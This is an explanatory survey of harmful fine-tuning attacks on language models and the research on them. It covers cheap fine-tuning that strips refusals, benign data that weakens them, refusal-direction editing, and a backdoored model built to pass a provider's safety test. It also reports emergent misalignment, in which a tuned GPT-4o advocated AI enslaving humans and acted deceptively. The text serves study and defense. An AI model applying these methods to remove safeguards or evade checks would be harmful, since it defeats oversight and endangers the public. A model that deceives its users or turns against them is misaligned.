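# Harmful fine-tuning attacks on language models and the defenses against them

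## Fine-tuning, safety training and who can undo it

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that weakens or removes a language model's safety behavior. It can be deliberate, or it can be an accident that nobody notices until the model answers a request it used to decline. It affects developers who publish models for anyone to download and companies that let customers fine-tune hosted models.

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers called parameters or weights. The weights determine how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. The program writes by choosing one token after another.

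Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. A pretrained model can continue almost any sort of document, including dangerous ones. In their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trace the whole problem to this stage, because harmful text in the pretraining data shapes the model before anyone teaches it to refuse.

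Safety training comes next and takes two main forms. In supervised training, developers train the model to reproduce safe answers, usually refusals, to harmful questions. In preference training, people mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. One common method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model on these comparisons and uses its scores as a reward when training the language model. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the second model and adjusts the language model's weights to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

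### What fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give the standard objective. For a dataset of n examples, it amounts to finding the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is its answer in the dataset, and π(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ) is the probability the model gives that answer. The negative logarithm turns this probability into an error, so an answer with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. At each step the training software works out which small change to the weights would lower the average error on a batch of examples, makes that change, and moves on to the next batch. The learning rate sets the size of the changes.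 OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference defines an epoch as one full cycle through the training data.

The formula has no term that preserves the model's earlier behavior. Supervised safety training minimizes the same quantity on a dataset of refusals, so minimizing it on answers that comply with harmful questions pushes the weights in the opposite direction.

Updating every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, so many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Where the model uses a weight matrix W, LoRA uses W + BA and trains only the two thin matrices B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an add-on of rank 8 holds 65,536, or 0.4% of that. A provider can then keep one copy of the base model and a small file per customer, which is why Huang and colleagues think LoRA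 suits large services. People also share these files. In one of the routes of attack that Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) list in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, someone publishes a tampered add-on and waits for others to merge it into their own models.

### Who controls what

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model controls everything that happens to it afterwards. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who chooses the data, the training objective, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates. The developer can defend the model only before releasing it. But a model that produces harmful text is of little use to the attacker if it has lost its fluency or general ability, so a defense can also succeed by making the attack ruin the model.

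Huang and colleagues doubt that developers should treat this case as a threat to themselves. They ask why people would attack their own model, and why the publisher should be held responsible for what it then produces. They add that defense looks close to hopeless when the user can train for longer. The liability question is fair, but a person who wants dangerous help can still get it from a private copy, whoever is legally responsible.

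A malicious customer of a hosted fine-tuning service has much less control. Zhang and colleagues describe a customer who uploads a dataset and starts the job, but has no access to the weights and cannot change the model's architecture, the loss function or the optimization process. OpenAI's developer reference lists a batch size, a learning-rate multiplier and a number of epochs that customers may set, along with a choice among supervised, preference and reinforcement methods, so Huang and colleagues' assumption that customers cannot control any training settings is slightly too strong. The provider controls everything else, and can filter the uploaded data, change the training algorithm, repair the model afterwards and monitor its outputs.

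OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organizations new to it on May 7, 2026. Under the schedule in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, even active customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

Wanting harmful answers is often enough motive for a customer to attack a model. Huang and colleagues imagine a customer who instead wants to frame the provider by drawing harmful answers from its own servers and then holding it liable. Such customers may exist.

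In the remaining case, a business unknowingly uploads harmful material in the chat logs or forum posts it has collected, because it lacks the means or the habit of checking them first. Huang and colleagues consider this more common than deliberate attacks.

Their survey describes both kinds of customer with one number, p, the share of the uploaded data that is harmful. A dataset of 1,000 examples with p = 0.1 contains 100 harmful ones, and p = 0 is benign fine-tuning. This is convenient because p describes only the data, and the provider also sees only the data and has to guess the customer's intent. But p leaves out the number of examples, the length of the training run and how well the harmful data is disguised, all of which affect the result.

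Huang and colleagues illustrate the effect of p with Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023. They safety-trained it themselves, then fine-tuned it to label the sentiment of short texts, mixing in different shares of harmful examples. The tuned model answered harmful questions more often as the share of harmful data increased. Its accuracy on sentiment hardly changed, so a customer who checked only that would not have noticed a problem.

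### What changes the model

Sorting attacks by what changes the weights is useful because different kinds need different defenses. The simplest attack uses only harmful data (p = 1). Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. The model complied with 1.5% of the harmful test requests before fine-tuning, 95.5% after five epochs, and all of them after twenty.

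Hosted services usually receive mixed data, with p between 0 and 1, because a customer with a real task has mostly ordinary examples to upload. Providers responded to the early attacks by screening uploads. Screening stops crude attempts with either wholly harmful or mixed data, and has pushed attackers to disguise their harmful examples.

Benign data passes such screening easily. In the same experiments by Zhang and colleagues, five epochs on school mathematics problems raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B fulfilled from 1.5% to 7.6%, and five epochs on database code raised it to 28.5%. The code dataset holds more than 60,000 examples, compared with 100 harmful pairs, so each pass through it involves hundreds of times as much training. Harmful data is therefore even more damaging relative to benign data than these figures suggest. Surveys disagree on how much damage benign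 data can do. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) suggests that seemingly harmless data may do damage comparable to that of a deliberate attack, while Huang and colleagues conclude that benign data remains weaker even when an attacker picks out the most damaging examples. Zhang's figures favor Huang's view, at least for data not selected for its effect.

Reinforcement learning with a harmful reward doesn't require a set of harmful answers to copy. The trainer supplies prompts and a scoring rule, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. If the rule rewards compliance with harmful requests, the model gradually becomes more likely to comply. Preference training is a simpler method, in which the attacker takes the comparisons that developers use for safety training and swaps the labels, so that the refusal becomes the rejected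 answer. Huang and colleagues list attacks by preference training from October 2023 and attacks by full reinforcement learning from the autumn of 2025.

Direct weight editing needs no fine-tuning. The attacker, who must hold the weights, calculates a change and writes it into them. The best-known example is abliteration, which removes the refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations that largely governs whether it refuses. How well editing works depends on the edit and the model. Li and colleagues found that some editing attacks that had succeeded on earlier models lost much of their effect on modern open ones. But Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, removed the refusal direction from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and got harmful answers more often than with GCG, by 58 to 91 percentage points depending on how they scored the answers.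 GCG adds machine-optimized text to the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

Related research studies backdoors, where training plants a hidden trigger and the model misbehaves only when the trigger appears. Li and colleagues distinguish backdoors from what they call safety alignment drift, a general shift that needs no trigger. Most research treats harmful fine-tuning as drift.

### Measuring harm and usefulness

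The harmful score is the share of a model's answers to harmful prompts that a classifier judges harmful. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that an attacked model fulfils, as scored by a stated judge. The two overlap heavily in practice, and Huang and colleagues note that papers use different names for the same property and measure it in different ways. Some researchers report the share of answers that a moderation model flags, some ask GPT-4 to rate each answer from 1 to 5, and some only search the text for stock refusal phrases.

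Usefulness needs a separate measure. For hosted services, this is accuracy on the customer's task, such as the share of mathematics problems with the correct final answer or of texts with the correct sentiment label. Where a task has no single right answer, researchers use a model's rating or overlap with a reference text. For open weights, Zloczower and colleagues measure general capability instead. They also define a harmful loss, which is the same average error as in the formula above but computed on harmful prompts and answers that comply with them. A lower harmful loss means that the model fits such answers more closely. On its own, it does not prove that an attack has worked, because the same training may have badly damaged the model's other abilities.

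The main weakness of most of these numbers is the judge, which decides whether an answer counts as a successful attack. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 answers, obtained with GCG, and compared the verdicts with the labels of one person, who counted 48 successes. Searching for refusal phrases missed only 7 of these but added 27 answers that the annotator did not count. The HarmBench classifier, which is common in this field and which Zhang and colleagues use, missed 21 and added 6. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 and added 45, in part because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Llama 2 looked more vulnerable than Llama 3 under one judge and less vulnerable under another, while the human labels showed little difference. The cutoff also matters. With identical ratings on a five-point scale, counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, while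 counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

Some of this is error, but some comes from an unstated choice about what counts as harm. A judge can score whether the model did as it was told or whether the output could hurt anyone, and an obviously absurd fake news story counts as harmful only by the first standard. The subject of the request also matters. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit material such as violence.

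The most critical assessment of judges is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human labels in which judges did only slightly better than chance on average. However, the human labelers saw only answers that an earlier judge had flagged as harmful, so the audit covers the doubtful cases and leaves out the many obvious refusals. It is good evidence that reported attack success rates are too high, but much weaker evidence about how much harm judges miss.

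Apart from the one edit to the refusal direction, these tests didn't use fine-tuned models, but their lesson applies to fine-tuning too, mainly when the measured differences are small. Judge error can't plausibly explain a rise in attack success rate from 1.5% to 95.5%, and all eight judges in the comparison by Wan and colleagues ranked the weight edit far above the prompt attack. But the choice of judge could account for the whole difference between two defenses that are three or four points apart. Benign fine-tuning can also produce false positives, because a model tuned on database code may answer a harmful request with an irrelevant database query, which a search for refusal phrases would count as a successful attack.

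### The assumption of 2022

A hosted service usually does its safety training once, before any customer's data arrives. Huang and colleagues explain that repeating the full training for every customer takes too much computation and may undo part of the customization. Training only beforehand makes sense if safety training survives fine-tuning, so that a model that refused dangerous requests when it left its developer would still refuse them after someone had taught it to sort reviews or write database queries. This assumption was common in 2022, and publishers of open weights depended on it even more than hosted services did, because they could not intervene after release. In October 2023, several research groups tested the assumption within days of one another and found that it did not hold.

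## A few harmful examples remove a model's refusals, 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small chat model whose weights Meta had published, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ran only on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI had recently begun to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo by uploading data. Both models had received extensive safety training and refused nearly every harmful request before fine-tuning.

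To measure the change, the researchers collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 compared each answer with the policy and rated it from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (the model did exactly as asked). The table gives the share of answers that scored 5 before and after fine-tuning.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2-Chat 7B |
|---|---|---|
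| 10 harmful question-and-answer pairs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 conversations that teach a new identity | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

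The starting values differ because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten pairs of harmful requests and answers cost less than $0.20. On Llama 2-Chat, the ten-example run updated the weights only five times. The models had become willing to comply with harmful requests in general. They can't have memorized the answers, because none of the test requests appeared in the training data.

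Because judges in this field are often unreliable, Qi and colleagues compared GPT-4's harmfulness ratings with their own on 400 answers. Agreement on whether an answer was harmful at all was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, although the raters were four of the paper's authors. Standard moderation tools did much worse. OpenAI's flagged about 10% of the answers from the GPT-3.5 Turbo model tuned on 100 harmful pairs, while GPT-4 gave 92% of them the top harmfulness score. Moderation tools mainly detect toxic or explicit language, so they can miss polite instructions for committing fraud.

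### More developers, larger models, lower costs

In the same month, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, showed that the problem extended beyond Meta's and OpenAI's models. They fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models from five organizations on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, which took about an hour on one GPU. They tested the models with 200 harmful questions on three subjects absent from the training data. Before fine-tuning, the models answered from 0% (both Llama 2 models) to 25.5% (Falcon 7B) of the questions. Afterwards, every model answered at least 98%. A program picked out the obvious refusals and people checked the remaining answers, so a faulty classifier can't explain the result.

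Yang and colleagues also found that 50 examples were enough to make Llama 2-Chat 13B answer 93% of the questions, and 500 raised this to 100%. According to their figures, Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make that model safe.

The training pairs were all in English, but the tuned Llama model also answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. The original model had answered about 19% in each of those languages and none in English, so its safety training was already weaker outside English. Each training pair contained one question and one answer, but when two people continued 30 unsafe conversations, the tuned model's next answer was unsafe in 28.

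These models had 7 or 13 billion parameters. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) attacked the largest Llama 2 model, the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it. They used LoRA and stored the original weights at reduced precision to save memory, so one GPU was enough. Producing the training data and renting the GPU cost less than $200 in total.

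They measured the refusal rate. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the tuned model refused five (0.6%). They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and for the tuned model a person also read every answer to catch refusals the search had missed. A refusal rate measures only whether a model declined, so it gives less information than Qi's scores about how useful the answers were.

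Lermen and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with a simple jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. On a separate set of 520 requests, the original Llama 2-Chat models still refused 35% to 55% of the time under the jailbreak. The tuned 70B model refused about 1% of the time without a jailbreak. To prevent misuse, the researchers withheld the tuned weights, the dataset and the exact method, so the number of training examples is unknown.

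The cost soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reported removing the safety training of Llama 3 8B in five minutes for less than $0.50, and that of the 70B version in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Newer fine-tuning methods cut these times to one minute for the 8B version and 30 minutes for the 70B. The result was an add-on file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone could attach to their own copy of Llama 3. One person can do the training and share the file, and many others can then use it without technical skill.

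### What the tuned models could still do

Yang and colleagues tested all eight models on knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, languages, reading and common sense to see whether the attack had weakened their other abilities. Across the six tests, no model's average fell by more than one point, and one model's rose by 2.6 points. After the attack by Lermen and colleagues, Llama 2-Chat 70B's score rose from 62% to 63% on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, and from 82% to 83% on HellaSwag, which tests common sense.

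Qi and colleagues found larger losses. On MT-Bench, which rates conversation from 1 to 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 8.00 to 7.46 after training on 100 harmful pairs. It fell to 6.62, about the level of Llama 2-Chat 13B, after training on the identity conversations. Training on the harmless Alpaca data lowered it almost as much, to 6.68, so the loss is not specific to attacks. Among legal tasks, accuracy on one causal reasoning task fell from 70.9% to 59.8% while scores on some others rose, so broad averages can hide losses in particular skills.

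The four studies are strong evidence that a little training removes refusals, but much weaker evidence of how much real harm the tuned models could do. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't account for how serious or realistic each harm would be, and Lermen and colleagues thought the potential for misusing the models of that time was limited.

### Training data with nothing harmful in it

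The ten identity conversations contained no harmful requests or answers, but they taught the model to adopt a new character that puts obedience first. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them, an early sign of the contest that followed between attackers and the providers screening their data. GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled 7.3% of the harmful requests after the shortest reported training run, 49.1% after a longer one and 87.3% after the longest.

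The test prompts also addressed the model as this new character. The original models fulfilled none of the requests under the same prompt, so the change came from the fine-tuning and not from the prompt alone.

Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct are public datasets that developers use to make models more helpful. Qi and colleagues found that one epoch of training on this data weakened the model's refusals in every case they tested, though much less than harmful data did. With longer training on Alpaca, the share of harmful requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled fell from 31.8% after one epoch to 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. The researchers think the longer runs damaged the model's ability to answer harmful questions well, which would lower this share without making the model any safer.

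In every fine-tuning run on benign data, the models gave harmful answers more readily to requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than to other kinds of harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suggest that the developers' safety data may have covered these subjects less well, or that the difference may come from the pretraining data. Later researchers have studied in much more detail why harmless data makes models more likely to answer harmful requests.

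### Why secret weights did not protect closed models

Before hosted fine-tuning, an outsider could influence a closed model only through prompts, and the provider could respond to each successful jailbreak with an update. Qi and colleagues observed that much of the 2023 debate about regulation assumed that adversaries couldn't modify the most advanced models. One proposed US framework emphasized licensing and testing before deployment.

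Hosted fine-tuning undermines this assumption. The customer never sees the weights, but the provider changes them to fit whatever data the customer uploads. The tests a model passed before release are then weak evidence of how a customer's tuned version behaves.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* that such attacks also worked on GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of preference training that uses a reward model.) A month earlier, Qi and colleagues had thought that GPT-4 might still resist them. Zhan, Fang and colleagues worked with OpenAI as part of a red-teaming effort, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and they could only upload data and choose the number of epochs.

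The training set was 340 harmful question-and-answer pairs, with answers written by a weaker open model. After fine-tuning, GPT-4 answered 56 of 59 harmful requests (94.9%), up from four (6.8%). Those four included borderline cases such as promoting gambling. One author graded the answers without knowing which model had written them, and counted partly harmful answers as successes. Fine-tuning on only about 30 examples produced nearly the same rate, but more of the answers were only partly harmful.

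Zhan and colleagues estimated the total cost at less than $245. Training GPT-4 accounted for about $63, and most of the rest was labor to write harmful prompts. GPT-4's general ability changed little. Its MMLU score fell from 82.0% to 81.3%, and its largest loss on any of five benchmarks was three points. It still far outperformed GPT-3.5 Turbo on most of these benchmarks, although its training answers came from a weaker model. This suggests that the attack mostly stopped GPT-4 from refusing to use knowledge it already had.

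Fine-tuning did not remove every refusal. The researchers wrote 16 more difficult requests, and the tuned model answered ten of them directly. It answered the other six only after several turns of conversation that got it to agree. The original GPT-4 still refused after the same turns.

OpenAI responded by filtering some harmful inputs from training data, but when Zhan and colleagues tried again, their dataset still passed. Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, a provider can also add its own safety examples to a customer's data. Qi and colleagues tested this by mixing 100 examples of refusals with 100 harmful pairs. The tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo then fulfilled 23.0% of harmful requests, compared with 91.8% without the refusals and 1.8% before fine-tuning.

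A provider can also test each tuned model before running it for the customer, but Qi and colleagues showed that an attacker could defeat such a test with a backdoor. Their backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled only 4.2% of ordinary harmful requests, so it looked nearly as safe as the original. When the requests included the hidden trigger, it fulfilled 63.3%. Closed models remained easier to defend than open ones, but only if the provider acted during and after the customer's training.

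### Damage that a customer does not notice

Honest customers have little reason to look for this kind of damage, because accuracy on their own task can stay almost the same, as it did in the sentiment-labeling experiment by Huang and colleagues. The harmful data fairly clearly caused the rise in harmful answers in that experiment, because Huang and colleagues used 1,000 examples in every fine-tuning run and changed only the mix of harmful and sentiment data. They also chose training settings gentle enough that sentiment data alone would do little harm.

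For comparison, they also fine-tuned a version of the model that had no safety training. The safety-trained version resisted somewhat better at first, but this resistance seemed to break down once the share of harmful examples was high enough.

Accuracy didn't reveal the damage because a model can learn to label film reviews correctly and to answer dangerous questions in the same training run. A customer who checks the result will usually measure its accuracy on more reviews, none of which contains a harmful request. The problem appears only when someone makes one, and by then the model may be part of a product. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that builds a tutoring app for schoolchildren and relies on the original model's safety.

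Huang and colleagues also found that training on harmful data lowered the harmful loss on examples the model had never seen. Harmful material in a customer's data can therefore affect unrelated requests. Their model's safety training used only 1,000 examples, compared with the roughly 100,000 that Yang and colleagues report for Llama 2-Chat. The experiment is good evidence that harm rises with the share of harmful training data, but it can't show how much harmful data a commercial model would tolerate.

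### The 2023 models and their successors

The closed models from these studies are being retired. The technology site Digital Matters (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* that OpenAI plans to retire the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on October 23, 2026, along with customers' fine-tuned versions. After that date, outsiders won't be able to repeat the attack on that version of GPT-4. Llama 2-Chat will remain available to anyone who has kept a copy. Lermen and colleagues had warned that a developer can't recall published weights, even if a model later proves easy to misuse.

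The method from 2023 still works on newer open models. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1 8B with 100 harmful pairs derived from Qi's data and tested it with requests from Qi's benchmark. They also tested Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Over five epochs, the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled rose from 23.6% to 98.5% for Mistral and from 12.1% to 98.8% for Qwen, and both reached 100% after ten. All three models came out in 2024, after the first studies had made the weakness public. These results don't show whether larger and more recent models hold up better.

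## Harmless training data also weakens safety, 2023 to 2026

Qi and colleagues found that one pass of training on everyday instructions, such as those in Alpaca and Dolly, made models more willing to help with harmful requests. Unlike harmful data, these instructions don't train a model to give the answers it had learned to withhold. Either certain examples in the harmless data caused this effect, or any further training would have. The difference matters to customers because they can remove bad examples but can't customize a model without training it.

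### Which harmless examples do the most damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the damaging examples. They used Llama 2-Chat 7B and removed harmful content and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly. They then ranked the remaining examples by their similarity to a few known harmful ones. One ranking compared the model's internal representations of the texts. The other compared gradients, which describe how training on an example would move the weights. Suppose that one training step on a harmless example z changes the weights from θ to θ′. The effect on a harmful example z′ is then approximately

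ℓ(z′; θ) − ℓ(z′; θ′) ≈ η ⟨∇ℓ(z; θ), ∇ℓ(z′; θ)⟩

Here ℓ is the model's error on one example, η is the learning rate and ∇ℓ is the gradient. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the total is positive, training on z also lowers the error on z′, so a harmless example can make a harmful answer more probable.

After training on 100 Alpaca examples from the top of the better ranking, the model fully complied with 71.0% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 13.0% after 100 random Alpaca examples and 65.8% after 100 openly harmful ones. For Dolly, the rates were 53.3% with the selected examples and 8.2% with random ones. The selected Alpaca examples also increased compliance in models that were not used to select them. Llama 3 8B complied with 57.0% of the requests after training on them, compared with 25.9% after random examples.

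Similarity to harmful data did not by itself reliably identify which harmless examples weaken safety. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by the simplest gradient comparison, the lowest-ranked examples weakened safety slightly more than the highest-ranked ones. The ranking worked only after they refined it.

Many of the most damaging examples were lists or mathematics. Fine-tuning on 100 random list questions from Alpaca raised the compliance rate to 39.4%, and 100 random mathematics questions raised it to 56.3%. The 100 random examples from the whole dataset had given 13.0%, but when He and colleagues rewrote their answers as lists, the rate rose to 55.5%, so format alone can cause much of the damage. They conjecture that a model's first few words largely decide whether it refuses, and that training it to open with a list number may displace the usual apology.

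### Predicting accidental damage

Later researchers looked for properties that a provider could check before training. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) compared the customer's data with the data used in safety training. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so Hsiung and colleagues safety-trained their own versions of Llama 2, some on the safety examples most similar to the customer's task and others on the least similar. After benign fine-tuning, the versions trained on similar examples had harmfulness scores 3 to 10 points higher than the others.

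That effect was modest and inconsistent. In one test with harmful data the order reversed, and in one with Alpaca a random choice of safety examples did worse than either extreme. The amount of safety data mattered more. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the 7B model's harmful score was 56.3% with 1,000 random safety examples and 32.3% with the full set of about 7,700.

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, found the opposite pattern. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on ORCA, another instruction dataset, and the model then answered almost none of the harmful requests. Yet ORCA was more similar to a public safety dataset than Alpaca or Dolly, both of which weakened the model's safety. All three similarities were close to zero, and Kim and colleagues doubt that similarity alone explains the result. The two studies measured similarity differently, so neither result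 refutes the other, but a provider could not yet rely on this test.

The clearest evidence on whether training itself does the damage comes from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025). They had Llama 3.2 1B answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The model ended up much less harmful than when it was fine-tuned on the datasets' original answers, with the same questions and training procedure. The damage therefore depends mainly on how much the new answers differ from what the model would have written.

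This may help explain the effect of an always-compliant tone. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Llama 2-Chat 7B failed to refuse 45.8% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on Qi's ten identity conversations, which teach obedience. That was more than twice the figure for all of Alpaca. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, argue that harmless data is dangerous when it trains a model to answer requests it would at first have refused and this carries over to other requests. Ordinary data contains few such requests. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B refused only 2% of the questions in He's chosen Alpaca set and 8% of those in the obedience set.

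*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) attributes the damage to the weights drifting gradually in dangerous directions, and scores each harmless example by how much it adds to that drift. If this is right, the length of training should matter as well as its content, and it did in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B for twenty epochs instead of five, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose by a further 16.5 points after training on database code, to 45.0%, and by 6.9 points after training on school mathematics, to 14.5%.

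### How much damage an ordinary customer should expect

He and colleagues chose examples because they would weaken safety, and few customers would assemble such a set by chance. Their study and Kim's allow an unusually close comparison with ordinary training, because both fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on Alpaca and Dolly and searched its answers to the same harmful requests for refusal phrases. The table gives the share of answers without such a phrase, which tends to overstate the harm.

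| Training run | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examples chosen for damage, by gradient (He and colleagues) | 95.8% | 74.4% |
| 100 random examples (He and colleagues) | 18.7% | 14.4% |
| Whole dataset (He and colleagues) | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| Whole dataset, standard settings (Kim and colleagues) | 18.5% | 16.0% |
| Whole dataset, best settings found (Kim and colleagues) | 8.1% | 4.6% |

Fine-tuning the same model on the same dataset gave 60.7% in one laboratory and 16.0% in another. Kim and colleagues then reduced the second figure to 4.6% by adjusting the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches averaged per update. They conclude that poor optimization causes much of the damage that earlier researchers attributed to fine-tuning itself. Large or noisy updates move the weights further from their safety-trained values than the task requires.

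Better training settings reduced the problem but did not remove it. For models fine-tuned on Dolly, they cut the rate of harmful answers from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5 3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Phi-3 3B. On requests written to get around refusals, Llama 2's rate fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%. Finding these settings also took trial and error, and a customer who never tests safety can't tell which settings preserve it.

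Fraser and colleagues used LoRA and a low learning rate, and repeated each run five times with different random seeds. Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly still made both of their models substantially more harmful every time. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama 3.2 1B fulfilled 73% to 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. The paper describes its Llama and Mistral models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the versions without chat training. If Fraser and colleagues used those versions, the models had little safety training to lose.

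Narrow tasks and short runs seem to do less harm. In *AsFT*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), Llama 2-Chat 7B had a harmful score of 2.4% after ten epochs on 1,000 clean examples of sorting news by topic. Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B on the collection of requests that He and Kim had used, and rated answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The models averaged between 1.00 and 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data, compared with 4.59 to 4.74 after training on openly harmful data.

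The examples that He and colleagues chose raised the average to 1.59 for Llama 3.1 8B and hardly moved Qwen3. At an average of 1.59, at most 15% of the answers can have received a 5, far below the 57.0% that He and colleagues reported for Llama 3 8B. The judges and training settings differed, so the newer models may not account for the whole drop. Wang and colleagues still raised the newer models' averages to between 2.08 and 2.82 with a dataset they wrote to do damage, although a moderation model flagged nothing in it.

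### Emergent misalignment

The experiments so far measured whether a fine-tuned model helps people who ask for something harmful. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found a different failure. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

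An emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to innocent questions, whereas a model that has only lost its refusals complies with harmful requests. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse direct harmful requests, so a safety test made up only of those requests could miss the problem.

Betley and colleagues published a fuller account in *Nature* in January 2026, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. According to a summary by Nature Asia (2026), the tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, which the original rarely did. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original gave none. The 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in everyday use.

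In one control, the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and Betley and colleagues found no emergent misalignment. This suggests that the apparent purpose of the code matters more than its flaws. In another experiment, they trained a backdoor into the model so that it wrote insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The model also misbehaved on other subjects only when the trigger was present.

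The effect appeared in several models, most strongly in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and it doesn't depend on code. OpenAI researchers, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), produced it by training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in several fields, including car maintenance. Correct advice and secure code did not produce it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice also caused it, as did training "helpful-only" models on bad advice. Developers train these models to be useful without teaching them to refuse, so they have few refusals to lose, which is further evidence that this effect is distinct from the loss of refusals. Other researchers have reproduced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. One case needed only a LoRA add-on of rank 1, the smallest possible.

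The OpenAI researchers trace the behavior to internal features that correspond to a kind of persona. On this account, a model that learns to give bad advice also becomes more like someone who would give it. That fits the security class result, where the person writing flawed code has an innocent reason, but it doesn't explain why the misbehavior varies so much across questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a question before the narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but no run that learned the narrow task equally well stayed better aligned. The careful training settings that limit the loss of refusals may therefore do little to prevent this misalignment.

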